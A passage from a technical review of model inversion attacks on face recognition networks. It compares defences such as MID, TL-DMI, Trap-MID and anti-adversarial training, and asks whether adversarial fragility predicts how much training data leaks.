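To explain why some defences work at all, Torp and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of four attack methods. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.0025, 0.0005 or 0.00001, on a scale from 0 to 1. All three limits are smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary image file, which is about 0.0039.

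On FaceScrub ResNet-152 networks, robust accuracy at 0.0005 fell in the same order as leakage under PPA:

| Defence | Robust accuracy at 0.0005 | PPA attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| BiDO | 84.7% | 78.0% |
| MID | 77.0% | 39.1% |
| TL-DMI | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Torp and colleagues then fitted a formula to 18 networks, covering these three defences and undefended networks:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·T + β₂·R₁ + β₃·R₂ + β₄·R₃.

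Here p is the expected attack accuracy, T is test accuracy, and R₁ to R₃ are the robust accuracies at the three limits. The formula fitted closely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.952 (1 would be a perfect fit) and an average error of about four points. Test accuracy added almost nothing once the formula included robust accuracy. But a formula with five coefficients can fit 18 networks closely without reflecting a general rule, and Torp and colleagues expected the relation to fail for negative smoothing, RoLSS and Trap-MID, which they thought blocked the attack's gradients.

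Their reasoning starts from two kinds of feature a classifier can use. Some are visible, like the shape of a nose, and survive a tiny change to the pixels. Others are patterns that people cannot make out, and a tiny change can destroy or fake them. A network that relies on these patterns classifies well but is easy to fool, and an attacker who inverts it recovers patterns that do not look like a face.

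*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* adds a geometric account. The attacker's generator can only draw faces, so the search can follow only the part of the gradient that corresponds to some change in a face. The alignment score is the length of that part divided by the length of the whole gradient. Smith and colleagues computed it for their FaceScrub ResNet-152 networks and found 0.42 for mild adversarial training, 0.14 for the undefended network and 0.01 for Trap-MID. The score was a poor predictor, with a pseudo-R² of only 0.085 on networks outside the fit. Under adapted attacks, the Mixup network leaked more than the negative smoothing network, despite its lower score (0.08 against 0.22). The score describes the path of one particular attack, which may be why it is a poor guide to a better one.

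### Training a network to be fragile

To test whether fragility causes the protection, Torp and colleagues built it in on purpose. Their method, anti-adversarial training, reverses adversarial training. At each step the trainer takes a photograph of Anna, picks another name at random, say Bea, and computes a minute change to the pixels that makes the current network answer "Bea". Adversarial training would teach the network to answer "Anna" anyway. Anti-adversarial training teaches it to answer "Bea", so that it learns to treat the invisible pattern as the signal. The quantity to minimise, averaged over the training photographs, is

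L(x, y) + λ · min over δ of L(x + δ, y′), with y′ ≠ y,

where L is the ordinary loss, x the photograph, y the right name, y′ the random one and δ the change to the pixels. The first term keeps the network accurate on normal photographs, and λ sets the weight of the second. For the main FaceScrub network, λ was 0.04 and δ could change each value by at most 0.00015.

The fall in PPA's attack accuracy from 84% to 6.5% comes from an experiment in which Torp and colleagues randomly chose five of ten ResNet-152 networks to get the extra term. Because the choice was random, this is much better evidence of cause than the regression. Smith and colleagues found that the protection also held against adapted attacks. On the FaceScrub ResNet-152, neither new version of PPA beat standard PPA's 5.8%, and IF-GMI reached 7.1%. The adversarially trained evaluation classifier accepted 4.2% of standard PPA's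 pictures.

The defence lowers robust accuracy. When changes were limited to 0.00001, about a four-hundredth of one brightness level, the defended network classified 11.9% of images correctly, against 93.9% for the undefended one. The practical loss to an owner is hard to judge, because an ordinary image file cannot store so small a change, and larger changes fool both networks. The undefended network's accuracy fell to 5.4% at 0.0025 and to zero at 0.031, about eight brightness levels. The trade-off matters more to an owner who needs a recogniser that resists altered images. Adversarial training provides some resistance, but the adapted attacks reached 96% on the more strongly trained network, as measured by the second evaluation classifier.

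Anti-adversarial training is also awkward to run. Accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly in the later epochs, and training occasionally failed when Torp and colleagues left out random crops and similar alterations. They saved the network whenever its validation accuracy was in a preset range. Increasing λ from 0.04 to 0.15 lowered test accuracy from 93.9% to 89.9% without improving protection. Zhang and Lan got weaker results with their own version. PPA's attack accuracy was 20.7% on a FaceScrub ResNet-152 and 56.4% on a CelebA DenseNet-121, compared with 65.1% on the undefended DenseNet-121.

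### How far the relation holds

Smith and colleagues tested the formula on 32 networks that were not used to fit it, including those with negative smoothing, Trap-MID, RoLSS, MIDRE, Mixup and adversarial training. With Torp and colleagues' published coefficients, the pseudo-R² was 0.317. They then refitted the formula to 16 networks of their own, again either undefended or defended with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, and applied it to the same 32.

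| Attack | Evaluation classifier | Pseudo-R² on the 32 networks | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPA | ordinary | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Best of standard and adapted | ordinary | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Standard PPA | adversarially trained | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Best of standard and adapted | adversarially trained | 0.740 | 16 points |

Smith and colleagues conclude that the exceptions came largely from weak attacks and a one-sided evaluation classifier. The errors shrink as they predict, but the biggest gain in pseudo-R², from 0.317 to 0.598, came from refitting the coefficients, before any change to the attack. In the refitted formula for adapted attacks with the ordinary classifier, test accuracy has by far the largest coefficient, whereas Torp and colleagues had found a coefficient near zero. The formula's predictions now partly reflect the older observation that more accurate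 networks leak more.

A typical error of 16 points also leaves room for large exceptions. On FaceScrub with a ResNet-152, the Trap-MID and TL-DMI networks are about equally fragile. Both have zero robust accuracy at 0.0025 and 0.0005, and 85.6% and 83.6% respectively at 0.00001. Under adapted attacks, however, the Trap-MID network leaked 87.3% and the TL-DMI network 45.9%. Trap-MID's fragility did not protect the people in its training data, probably because the planted triggers made the network fragile without removing the visible features it had learned.

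A stricter test would be to run adapted attacks on Zhang and Lan's heavily mixed network. They present Mixup as a defence that loses little robustness, since it gave up 0.12 to 0.28 points of robust accuracy at 0.0005 for each point of attack accuracy it removed, against 1.30 to 1.78 for anti-adversarial training. That ratio depends on the attack. For the lightly mixed network of Smith and colleagues, it is 0.19 with the standard attack and about 1.0 with the adapted ones, roughly the same as for their anti-adversarial network. Given the accuracies that Zhang and Lan report for their FaceScrub ResNet-152, the refitted formula for adapted attacks predicts an attack accuracy of about 83%, where standard PPA reached 10.9%. If an adapted attack also stayed near 10.9%, that would answer the question Smith and colleagues leave open, whether any practical defence can protect the training data without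 making the network easier to fool.
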